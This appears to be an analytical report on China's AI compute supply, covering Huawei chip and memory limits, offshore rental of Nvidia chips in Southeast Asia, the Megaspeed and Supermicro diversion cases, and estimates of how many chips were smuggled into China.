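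The tightest limit at present is memory. The best AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor. Without it, a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of it in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity. Epoch's estimate for 2026 therefore depends on four sources of memory:

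| Source of memory | Huawei chip | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory without HBM, probably Chinese | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled HBM | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |

Huawei has designed its products around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The 950PR is meant for processing prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched, so it can use slower memory. Generating the answer one token at a time needs much more bandwidth, so Huawei reserves its HBM for the 950DT, which is meant for that step.

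Chinese HBM alone would support far fewer chips. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia can obtain 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei could from Chinese suppliers. Nvidia also pairs each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much computing power, so the total gap in computing power would be almost 200 to one. By 2028 Chinese memory factories should have narrowed the HBM gap to 11 to one, but Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte will have grown to nine to one, leaving a total gap of about 100 to one. More memory would then help Huawei less, because its processors would also limit its computing power.

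Epoch AI tests this conclusion against cases that favour Huawei. If Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled HBM in 2028 as Chinese suppliers could provide, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's. If Chinese memory production grew very rapidly, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, or 12 to 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. These forecasts depend on outside estimates of factory capacity and on guesses about how much of CXMT's HBM Huawei will get, but only enormous errors would reverse the conclusion.

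The size of the gap depends on the measure. By memory bandwidth, the chips Huawei makes with Chinese HBM would amount to 3.2% of Nvidia's output in 2028, about three times Huawei's share by arithmetic throughput. On paper, Huawei is therefore less far behind in running models than in training them, but its software is less mature than Nvidia's, which lowers its chips' performance in practice.

Huawei's outlook was better in 2025, when Blablová and Rahman found that the best Western chip was three times as fast as the best Chinese one at 16 bits, down from about ten times in 2018. Nvidia's B300 is now almost seven times as fast as the Ascend 950 at 4 bits, and Epoch AI expects that lead to reach 17.5 times in 2027. These figures don't show a single trend because they use different precisions. Even so, Huawei's latest chip is slower at 8 bits than its predecessor. It also has smaller processor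 dies, probably because SMIC can make small dies with fewer defects.

### How Huawei joins weaker chips together

Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them over high-speed links. Nvidia's current systems connect 72 chips this way, all in one rack. Each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others, even when all of them are sending at once, but only 100 gigabytes a second outside the rack. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 chips across 16 racks at 400 gigabytes a second each, using copper cables inside the racks and optical links between them.

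The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due in the last quarter of 2026 and joins 8,192 chips. Huawei can't give every chip a clear path to every other at that size, so it groups 64 chips into a rack, 16 racks into a pod and eight pods into the whole machine. Neighbouring chips exchange data quickly, but messages between distant chips pass through shared switches and may have to queue. Huawei's stated speed of one terabyte a second per chip is the rate at which a chip can put data into the network, and the data may reach a distant chip more slowly.

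Performance therefore depends on keeping related work close together. Mixture-of-experts models suit this design. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token, so an operator can spread the experts over many chips and store less on each one. Epoch AI considers large systems the area where Huawei competes best with Nvidia. But Huawei hasn't published the network measurements needed to tell how well the SuperPoD will work, and a system with 8,192 chips should not count as a hundred times better than one with 72.

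The approach uses a lot of electricity. Blablová and Rahman list the 910C at 752 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 700 watts, and Nvidia's B200 at 2,250 trillion on 1,000 watts. The B200 does about twice as much calculation per joule. Multiplied out for complete systems, the difference looks like this:

| System | Peak 16-bit speed | Power for the chips alone |
|---|---|---|
| 384 Ascend 910C chips | 289 petaflop/s | 269 kilowatts |
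| 72 Nvidia B200 chips | 162 petaflop/s | 72 kilowatts |

Huawei's system is 1.8 times as fast but draws 3.7 times the power, so its weaker chips need roughly twice the power for the same amount of computing. Its optical links also need more power than copper. The cool climate in western China offsets only a small part of this extra demand. Chinese data centres averaged 1.5 watts of total power for every watt of computing in 2021, and the rules for western sites require less than 1.2, a saving of about 20%. China can afford the extra electricity where it is cheap, but it needs more power plants and buildings for the same amount of AI.

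### Horinger, a Huawei data centre from above

The Horinger cluster in Inner Mongolia is one of the ten clusters in East Data, West Compute, and Huawei owns the AI chips at a large site there. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has about 81,000 H100 equivalents, uses 170 megawatts for its computing equipment and cost $6.4 billion. The estimated cost is slightly more than all direct investment in the eight hubs up to June 2024.

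Researchers calculated the power mainly from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. To tell when a building had started work, they looked for signs such as water vapour above the cooling towers and coloured streaks that moving fan blades leave in an image. Company disclosures and the availability of Huawei's chips helped them turn power into computing capacity. Their timeline shows how quickly the site has grown:

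| Date | Buildings in operation | Compute (H100e) | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 19,000 | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | 2 | 41,000 | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | 3 | 81,000 | 170 MW |
| December 2026 (projected) | 4 | 104,000 | 216 MW |
| February 2028 (projected) | 5 | 141,000 | 351 MW |

Horinger now uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. Colossus needed 1.5 kilowatts per chip in March 2025, and that probably includes cooling, which the Horinger figure leaves out. The fifth building would use 3.6 kilowatts per H100e, or 135 megawatts for 37,000 H100e. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will fill it with the 950DT, which has about half the H100's 8-bit speed but similar memory bandwidth.

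### Importing chips by agreement

The Gulf states' programmes begin with diplomacy, because American export law requires a licence for the best chips. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. Europe 2031 also lists three Saudi projects, one of 1.5 gigawatts and two of 1 gigawatt each. Together these plans total 8.5 gigawatts, more than four times the capacity Europe is expected to have by the end of 2026.

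The agreements set conditions on investment and security. The UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and to strengthen its protections against the diversion of American technology. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and Humain, a Saudi state-backed one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements.

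At 1,200 watts each, the 35,000 authorised processors draw 42 megawatts, less than 1% of the power planned for the Abu Dhabi campus. American companies also need permission to bring in chips for their own data centres there. The Gulf states pay for land, buildings and power plants years ahead, while the US government decides on the chips one licence at a time. This gives the United States continuing leverage and leaves the Gulf states with most of the risk if a later administration changes the policy.

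### Public and private capacity compared

Public programmes are small compared with private construction. The table converts chip counts into H100 equivalents (H100e) using peak 16-bit speed. The figures for the gigafactories are based on the assumption that their chips are as fast as the B200.

| Project | Approximate size (H100e) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Equinox, US | 23,000 | delivery expected in 2026 |
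| Huawei Horinger, China | 81,000 | in operation |
| G42's licence, UAE | 88,000 | authorised in November 2025 |
| Solstice, US | 227,000 | announced, funding unclear |
| xAI's two Memphis clusters, US | 550,000 | in operation at the end of 2025 |
| Five gigafactories, EU | 1.1 million | planned |

No public machine on this list would let a government train models on the scale of the leading companies. Nvidia will produce the equivalent of about 63,000 H100 chips a day in 2026, so Solstice would take less than four days of its output. Equinox, Solstice and all five gigafactories together would take about 6% of a year's output. Anthropic's agreement to rent xAI's clusters is worth up to $15 billion a year, three times the $5 billion that the White House announced for Genesis.

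Governments can still use a small stock of chips for work that companies would not pay for. Genesis had funded 297 projects by October 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). National laboratories lead 87 of the first 278 and universities lead 168, according to TechNews' *美國能源部 Genesis Mission 首批獲選 278 項計畫出爐，AI 加速能源與國安科研突破* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026) reports more than 5,000 proposals, so fewer than 6% were funded. Horizon serves academic researchers, and Europe's AI factories also give computing time to start-ups and small firms.

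Access to the Chinese clusters is more commercial. Companies rent racks or run their own services there, and DeepSeek has deployed a model at the Wuhu cluster. Local governments are customers too. The city of Qingyang, for example, uses DeepSeek's software for public services. Amazon's cloud business is among the investors in the Ningxia hub.

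## Renting restricted chips in third countries

A Chinese company that cannot import Nvidia's best chips can rent them abroad. Until November 2026, American law generally allowed this because the export rules controlled where chips were sent but not who logged in to them. iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company under US sanctions since 2019, was an early renter. Its employees told the Financial Times that renting the Nvidia A100s it could not buy was expensive but workable, according to ForkLog's *Media*. Larger companies have since rented whole clusters and trained some of China's leading models on them.

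### How an offshore rental works

An operator from outside China buys the servers and imports them lawfully into a country such as Malaysia. It installs them in a data centre, often in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and leases the capacity to a Chinese customer. The customer's engineers connect from China, copy their code and training data to the cluster, start and monitor the training run, and download the weights at the end. The chips stay in the data centre, but the customer has the model in China and can run it on any suitable hardware.

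The technology site TechSpot, summarising a Financial Times report, describes long leases that complied with the export rules because the operator kept legal control of the chips. Chinese companies moved more of their training offshore after April 2025, when Washington restricted sales of the H20, the slower chip that Nvidia had designed for China. DeepSeek, however, kept training at home because it had accumulated enough Nvidia chips before the bans.

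Chinese companies increasingly run their trained models on domestic chips. This suits Huawei's chips, which are less far behind in running models than in training them.

### The reported deals

The best-documented case, one of the smallest, involves about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which The Wall Street Journal traced from California to a data centre in Jakarta. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up developing AI for finance and health, uses them remotely. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker. PC Gamer reports that a third of Aivres's parent company belongs to Inspur, a Chinese firm that the US government blacklisted in 2023. Aivres then sold 32 server racks of 72 chips each (2,304 in total) to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million. The chips stayed in Indonesia, contrary to PC Gamer's statement that they "made their way to China". Tom's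 Hardware notes that lawyers considered the deal legal for this reason.

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian firm, on a far larger project, a cluster of 500 racks in Malaysia. The cluster would have 36,000 B200 chips, and Aolani would own and operate it, according to Tom's Hardware. Aivres is again the supplier. The Decoder reports that ByteDance was also discussing capacity in Indonesia.

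ByteDance's relationship with the American cloud company Oracle is older and probably involves more chips. Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, credit that relationship with making Johor the world's second-largest AI hub. ChinaTalk had no confirmed chip count for the two companies' cluster there, which it called the biggest variable in its estimate of rented compute.

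Even less is known about Alibaba's rentals. People with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that the company trains its Qwen models partly in data centres in Singapore and Malaysia, but TechSpot's account does not name the operators or give the number of chips. Alibaba also has its own data centres in Malaysia and opened a sixth in November 2026. Chips in these centres should not be counted as rented Nvidia chips, and ServerNews' *Alibaba запустила шестой ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026) describes the company as trying to replace foreign AI chips.

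Tencent, the owner of WeChat, has made at least two deals to rent restricted chips abroad. The first is a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 B200s, according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026). The second is with the British neocloud Nscale for 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia. The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported the Nscale deal and put the company's total leases to Chinese firms at about $3 billion, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026).

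The table counts each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100s, the ratio that ChinaTalk takes from Epoch AI for the B200.

| Customer | Operator and location | Chips | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indosat, Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwell | 5,800 |
| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | 36,000 B200, planned | 90,000 |
| ByteDance | Oracle, Malaysia | no confirmed count | unknown |
| Alibaba | unnamed operators, Singapore and Malaysia | not reported | unknown |
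| Tencent | Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 B200 | 38,000 |
| Tencent | Nscale, Indonesia | 6,000 GB300 | 15,000 |

The four deals with chip counts total about 148,000 H100e, and ByteDance's planned cluster accounts for most of that.

### Who bears the risk

Operators usually find a tenant before they buy this much hardware. Indosat bought its racks only after Aivres had lined up INF Tech as the customer, according to Fudzilla. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, argue that a neocloud needs capital, a committed customer and a data centre all at once. A long lease makes it easier to raise the capital, because lenders can count on the rent. Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. Some also pay in advance, as Alibaba reportedly did with Megaspeed, a Singapore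 firm that the US has since blacklisted over suspected diversion.

Much of Aolani's business could depend on one tenant, ByteDance. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reports that Aolani told the Wall Street Journal it was operating about $100 million worth of hardware, and that the ByteDance cluster could cost more than $2.5 billion. A company can hardly pay for a 25-fold expansion out of its own earnings, so most of the money has to come from lenders, suppliers or ByteDance itself.

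Judging by reported prices, the Japanese provider renting chips to Tencent would probably lose money if Tencent left halfway through the contract, unless the provider found another customer for chips that were by then several years old. The deal works out at $80,000 a chip over the whole contract. Indosat paid about $43,000 a chip. The Aolani hardware would cost more, about $69,000 a chip, perhaps because that figure includes more networking equipment. If the Japanese provider's costs were in this range, it would have to collect between 54% and 87% of the rent to cover the hardware, before paying for electricity, buildings and interest.

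The Chinese customer risks losing access in the middle of a training run, and it has no right to take the chips to China.

Both risks became more serious in November 2026, when a US rule restricted remote access. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, quotes a former manager of a Malaysian data centre project who thinks up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". According to the same source, operators may have reserved large amounts of electricity, half of it for Chinese clients, and would owe penalties if they did not use it. A property consultant in Johor expects projects that rely on Chinese customers to have trouble raising money. American investors could bear some of the losses. Faisal (2026), in *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia*, summarises a New York Times analysis that found nearly $7.5 billion of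 American investment in companies with Chinese ties that build, supply or run data centres in the region.

Nvidia had begun to restrict the trade before the rule. *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July the company more than halved its list of Asian customers cleared to buy AI chips. By early November it was telling cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. According to Radar Digital's *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (2026), Nvidia gave this guidance verbally and for new contracts only, and it is unclear whether partners must follow it. If they must, an operator like Aolani would need non-Chinese customers for slightly more capacity than it leased to ByteDance. Later in November, CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia* (2026) reported that the company had stopped shipping chips to the region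 altogether.

### Why Malaysia became the hub

Johor has land and power a short drive from Singapore, a business centre with little room for large data centres. *Malaysia's Data Center Boom* also credits natural resources and a government that welcomes investors. Operators there could buy advanced chips without the case-by-case American approval that the Gulf states need. But other countries had some of these advantages, and if Ontiveros and colleagues are right, ByteDance's decision to rent from Oracle in Johor set it apart.

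Malaysia has also stayed open to both the United States and China, whose technology giants are each investing billions of dollars in data centres there (Satariano and Wu, 2026, *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA*). In the first nine months of 2026 the government approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing, more than a third of all approved investment.

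The country's 117 data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, according to its trade minister. That is nearly four-fifths of the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the start of 2026, so it must include a great deal of electricity for buildings that do not exist yet. A better guide to what is running is Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026), which follows one Johor campus mainly through satellite images and company disclosures:

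| Date | Compute (H100e) | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 34,000 | 50 MW |
| January 2026 | 282,000 | 240 MW |
| October 2026 | 584,000 | 473 MW |

This campus has about seven times the compute of Huawei's site at Horinger. Epoch AI lists the owner of its chips as unknown.

Only part of the region's capacity serves China. The New York Times found that companies with Chinese part-owners or customers had built at least 29 of 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Mustaffa notes that Malaysian sites also host social media and online shopping, which would leave some operators less exposed to the new rule.

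Chinese developers have also looked for chips outside Malaysia. In the summer of 2026, a White House adviser said that Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand (China Money Network, *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips*, 2026). By November, Moonshot was reportedly seeking capacity from European neoclouds (Hess, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, 2026). Three people told Reuters that other Chinese companies were hurrying to reserve chips abroad before Washington acted (The Business Times, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, 2026). Pressure on Malaysia alone would therefore have shifted some of the demand to other countries.

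### How much compute Chinese companies rent

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The upper figure, unlike the lower one, is the total compute available for anyone to rent. To calculate it, King starts with the 20 million H100e that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025 and removes sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips, which leaves about 16 million. Subtracting the compute that cloud companies set aside for American frontier labs leaves 11 million, and sorting through a remaining group of smaller buyers reduces this to 9 million.

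That number is an upper bound, which Chinese companies could reach only if no other customer in the world rented anything. King does not treat it as likely. The lower figure comes from press reports of actual rentals, and King thinks it is probably close to the truth if those reports are accurate.

ChinaTalk's simulation also starts from reported projects, and produces a median of 1.03 million H100e with a range of 0.6 to 1.8 million. It gives each project a range of possible sizes, which is narrow for INF Tech, where the count is confirmed, and wide for ByteDance and Oracle in Johor. The ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia are based on tender documents and other reports. The simulation then applies the multiplier for undiscovered rentals. The low end of its overall range is below King's supposed minimum, which is possible because a press report can exaggerate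 a deal or describe chips that have not arrived.

The two estimates are close, but they draw on much of the same journalism, so their agreement is little reason to trust them more. The deals with published chip counts make up only 22% of King's lower figure and 14% of ChinaTalk's median, even including Aolani's planned cluster. Most of each estimate therefore comes from clusters whose size outsiders have had to guess, especially the one ByteDance rents from Oracle.

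Nick Corvino's demand-side estimate for ChinaTalk, a total of 2.8 million H100e, offers another check, though a rough one. Subtracting the 1.82 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China leaves about 1 million for rentals. That looks like a good match, but smuggling is so uncertain that the remainder could be from 0.1 to 1.2 million even if Corvino's total is exactly right.

Cloud companies could remove most of this guesswork by disclosing how much they rent to Chinese firms. King knows of no provider that shares this figure with the public or the US government, and ChinaTalk considers neoclouds the least understood part of the market. Officials seem to have lacked a count too, since in August 2026 the enforcement arm of the Bureau of Industry and Security was still drawing up a list of countries where Chinese firms rent Nvidia chips, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China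 rents the Nvidia chips*.

Both estimates date from the spring of 2026, and the DayOne campus alone has added about 300,000 H100e since then. If Chinese companies rent much of that capacity, the current total could be well above ChinaTalk's median. Roughly a million H100e remains the most reasonable guess, though the true total could plausibly be half or twice that.

### Whether distance prevents training

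ChinaTalk doubts that these clusters are useful for large training runs because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Johor, and light in a glass fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a message and its reply need at least 26 milliseconds. That would be a serious delay between two chips working on the same step, but an engineer checking on a run would hardly notice it.

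Most of the data traffic in training stays inside the cluster, so only the code, training data, progress reports and finished weights have to travel between countries. A training set of 20 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, is 80 terabytes and takes about a week to send over a one-gigabit-per-second line. A trillion weights at one byte each take a little over two hours to send back. These delays are small for a training run that lasts months, and a faster line or shipping the data on disks would shorten them.

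Distance would matter if a company split one training run between Shenzhen and Johor. The two sites would have to exchange corrections for every weight after each step, which would take hours over the same line. A developer can avoid this by renting enough chips in one place.

TechSpot reports that Alibaba and ByteDance did part of their large-scale training on clusters outside China, citing people familiar with the work. Those sources are anonymous, but their account fits the size of the contracts, since few companies would lease 36,000 chips for years if they could not train on them.

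The size of a rented cluster is a more serious limit. Tan points out that INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. The planned Aolani cluster, at 90,000 H100e, would have nearly half the computing power that Colossus had in March 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* lists cross-border latency, small allocations, queues and limited freedom to customise the machines as drawbacks of renting. According to the article, developers who rent enough systems may still train without much trouble. Rented Blackwell chips can still be useful, although insiders told the Wall Street Journal that renting them had been costly and awkward.

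China's rules on sending user data abroad are a more plausible limit than distance. One ChinaTalk reader considered them the bigger obstacle, but gave no example of a training run they had prevented. The rules matter most when a company wants to use overseas servers to train on its Chinese users' conversations or answer their questions. They matter much less for public web text, or for data that ByteDance collects from users outside China. A great deal of training can still go offshore, since a company can also do the first, largest stage abroad and bring the weights home to refine them on Chinese user data.

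### Renting inside the United States

Chinese companies have also rented chips in the United States. According to Data Center Dynamics, The Information reported that ByteDance was using Nvidia's best chips there through Oracle, and that the state-owned China Telecom had sought a similar arrangement with other providers. Alibaba and Tencent reportedly talked to Nvidia about setting up their own data centres in the country.

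The US government can put pressure on an American cloud provider wherever its chips are, but it has much less hold over an Indonesian telecoms company once the chips have arrived. Oracle is an American company whether it serves ByteDance from Johor or from Texas. Osawa and Holmes, in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips*, found that Google and Microsoft were also offering Chinese companies Nvidia chips in data centres outside China.

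There is less evidence that Chinese companies rent chips inside the United States. Tan thinks they prefer third countries because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily on US soil. Cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what their customers run, but they are technically able to, and US surveillance law can compel American providers to hand over information about foreigners abroad. A Chinese developer that trains its models in the United States therefore risks exposing its work to the US government, which is trying to slow its progress. Tan expects some companies to accept that risk if the US government restricts only foreign data centres.

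## Smuggled chips and the means of tracing them

Unlike a company that rents chips abroad, a smuggler brings them into China, where neither the seller nor the US government can reach them. Export officials call this diversion, a term that covers any movement of controlled chips to an unauthorized place, user or use. Selling restricted chips is not illegal inside China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), so the hard part is getting them out of the legitimate supply chain. A cloud company is well placed to divert chips because it has a good reason to buy thousands at a time.

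### Why a cover company looks like a real host

Some cloud companies install every chip they buy and rent out the computing. Others are little more than shell companies that pass the chips on. A company can also rent out most of its chips and resell the rest. This arrangement is the hardest to detect because an inspector will find a working data centre full of servers.

To establish that chips are missing, the inspector needs a complete list of purchases from every supplier. The inspector also has to see every site at about the same time, or the company could show the same servers twice. Even then, a shortfall may be innocent, because chips can be in transit or in a warehouse until a building has power. Payments from China don't prove smuggling either, because they could be for a lawful rental.

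Electricity use is another way to check whether chips are running at a site. Fifty thousand of Nvidia's B200 chips, at 1,000 watts each, draw 50 megawatts before cooling, and a power company can tell whether a site uses that much. A low meter reading means the chips are not running there, but they could be in China or still in their crates.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, became an official Nvidia partner in November 2023. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026) reports that Alice Huang, its chief executive until 2025, controlled the company until late 2023, when she transferred her ownership to another Singapore firm, Swiftdata. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade through public records, describes a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

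Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, containing at least 136,000 chips, according to press reports that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000, more than a third of the total, is the most specific public evidence against the company. If Nvidia counted before the last deliveries arrived, the real gap is smaller. Epoch AI estimates that the missing chips amount to about 111,000 H100 equivalents, and the range in its model runs from none of them having reached China to all of them.

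The US Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing what it called suspicious activity. According to the US account in The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, US agents and Singaporean officers carried out an on-site check and interviewed Alice Huang, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. As of late November 2026, no authority had found that Megaspeed broke the export rules.

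Megaspeed also had a large Chinese customer, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions. Apex paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity in Southeast Asia, an unnamed source told Reuters. In return, the companies pledged some of their assets to Apex. The source called such prepayments common. AsiaOne adds that one of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiaries, Speedmatrix, reportedly pledged its entire business, which had assets of 8.8 billion ringgit (about $2.2 billion) at the end of 2024.

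The pledge is consistent with an ordinary rental, because a tenant that pays years ahead would want security. But if Megaspeed defaulted, a company owned by Alibaba would have a claim on servers it would have needed an American licence to buy.

Export controls can depend partly on chipmakers helping to check where their chips go. A personal tie between a chipmaker's executive and a customer could weaken those checks.

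On the same day, Megaspeed announced that an American law firm would count its chips and review its compliance, according to AFP's *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026). The company calls its business "legitimate and lawful" and says that Alice Huang left on 30 August 2025.

Singapore has been investigating under its own laws since February 2025, and its police are looking for false declarations in the purchase of servers. They found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed such offences, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. They did not investigate her for espionage. The government has barred her from returning. Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. Singapore complains that it has received only "limited" help from the United States.

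On 23 November, four days after the new American rule on remote access took effect, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security put Megaspeed, four of its subsidiaries, Swiftdata and Apex on its Entity List. Nobody may send controlled items to a listed organisation without a licence, and the bureau will normally refuse applications to supply any of these seven.

BIS based the listings on a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. It did not find that diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and calls its listing "erroneous". Alibaba will "seek all legal avenues" to defend its rights, according to Liang's *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (2026).

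The listing therefore adds little to the evidence about the 50,000 chips, and it came 17 months after the on-site check. Nvidia's ban had stopped direct sales much sooner, but neither measure recovers chips already shipped.

### The Supermicro prosecution

American prosecutors have accused three people connected to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a large American server maker, of conspiring to ship servers with $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese customers in 2024 and 2025, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2026). One of the three, Liaw, co-founded the company. The indictment does not name Supermicro itself.

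The servers allegedly went first to a buyer identified in the indictment as Company-1, which appears not to be Megaspeed. Prosecutors say that Company-1 could not have stored or used so many machines and that brokers sent most of them on to China. The cover company's lack of space is evidence that the servers went elsewhere. Megaspeed, by contrast, had real data centres holding tens of thousands of chips.

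Epoch AI reads the indictment as alleging that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025 alone. FDD gives $150 million for the same two months, possibly because someone transposed the digits. Epoch AI estimates that the whole scheme involved about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, or the equivalent of 141,000 H100s.

The case also shows how a smuggler might deceive an auditor. SoftwareSeni, a software company's blog, mentions warehouses of dummy servers and serial-number labels swapped using a hair dryer. An auditor who checked the labels against a list of purchases could have found every number even though the real machines were gone.

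### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods, one starting from chips that left legitimate channels and the other from chips on sale in China.

For the first method, Epoch AI lists 12 alleged cases, totalling 282,000 H100e. Supermicro and Megaspeed make up nine-tenths of that. The model then reduces the total to allow for false reports and for chips that never arrived, and raises it to allow for smuggling that nobody detected. The middle of Epoch's assumptions for each case gives roughly these figures:

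| Case | Alleged or missing (H100e) | Share assumed to reach China | Result (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 141,000 | 75% | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 50% | 55,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 30,000 | 100% | 30,000 |
| Total | 282,000 | | 191,000 |

Epoch AI also assumes that reports are about 80% accurate, which reduces 191,000 to 153,000. If the known cases are a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is about 610,000. The full simulation has a median of 530,000 for this method.

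The estimate depends most on the detection rate. Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible, although a note to its study gives 60% as the upper end. With the same 153,000, a rate of 10% implies 1.5 million H100e and 80% implies 190,000. These figures span almost the whole of the simulation's range, 180,000 to 1.6 million, so better evidence about individual cases would narrow that range very little. The central rate of 25% is based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, where investigators detect about a quarter and a third of cases respectively.

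The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The middle values on a logarithmic scale are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, which gives 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers, which raises the total to about 146,000. Over the two years, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100e.

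The two medians are fairly close, but the ranges are so wide that they could easily have agreed by chance. The dealer method also uses an earlier study, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024. ChinaTalk based its lower total of 452,000 H100e on the same study. Epoch AI's total is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's. About half of that gap comes from counting more chips, and half from assuming newer ones. None of the three estimates is a fully independent check on the others.

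Chinese trade statistics show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysian statistics show only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. It makes sense that the Malaysian figure is lower, because exporters there have a strong reason to disguise the cargo, while Chinese importers have little reason to hide a purchase that is legal in China.

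Malaysian customs officers found a shipment disguised this way in June 2026. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) describes 72 servers, declared as ordinary computer parts, in the free-trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport. If the servers had left Malaysia and the Chinese importer had declared them correctly, they would have added $13 million to the mismatch.

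National trade records often disagree for reasons unrelated to smuggling, however. One country may leave out goods that only pass through a free-trade zone, and the two may value or classify the same shipment differently. Some of the servers may not have held restricted chips. If the whole $3.2 billion gap represented smuggled chips, in the same mix as in the Supermicro case, it would equal about 180,000 H100e, or a quarter of Epoch's median estimate. Adding that figure to the known cases could count some chips twice.

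Individual shipment records show much less. C4ADS traced 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. That is less than 0.5% of the Malaysian gap. The group also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for about $30,000 each. The sellers had bundled the chips into larger contracts.

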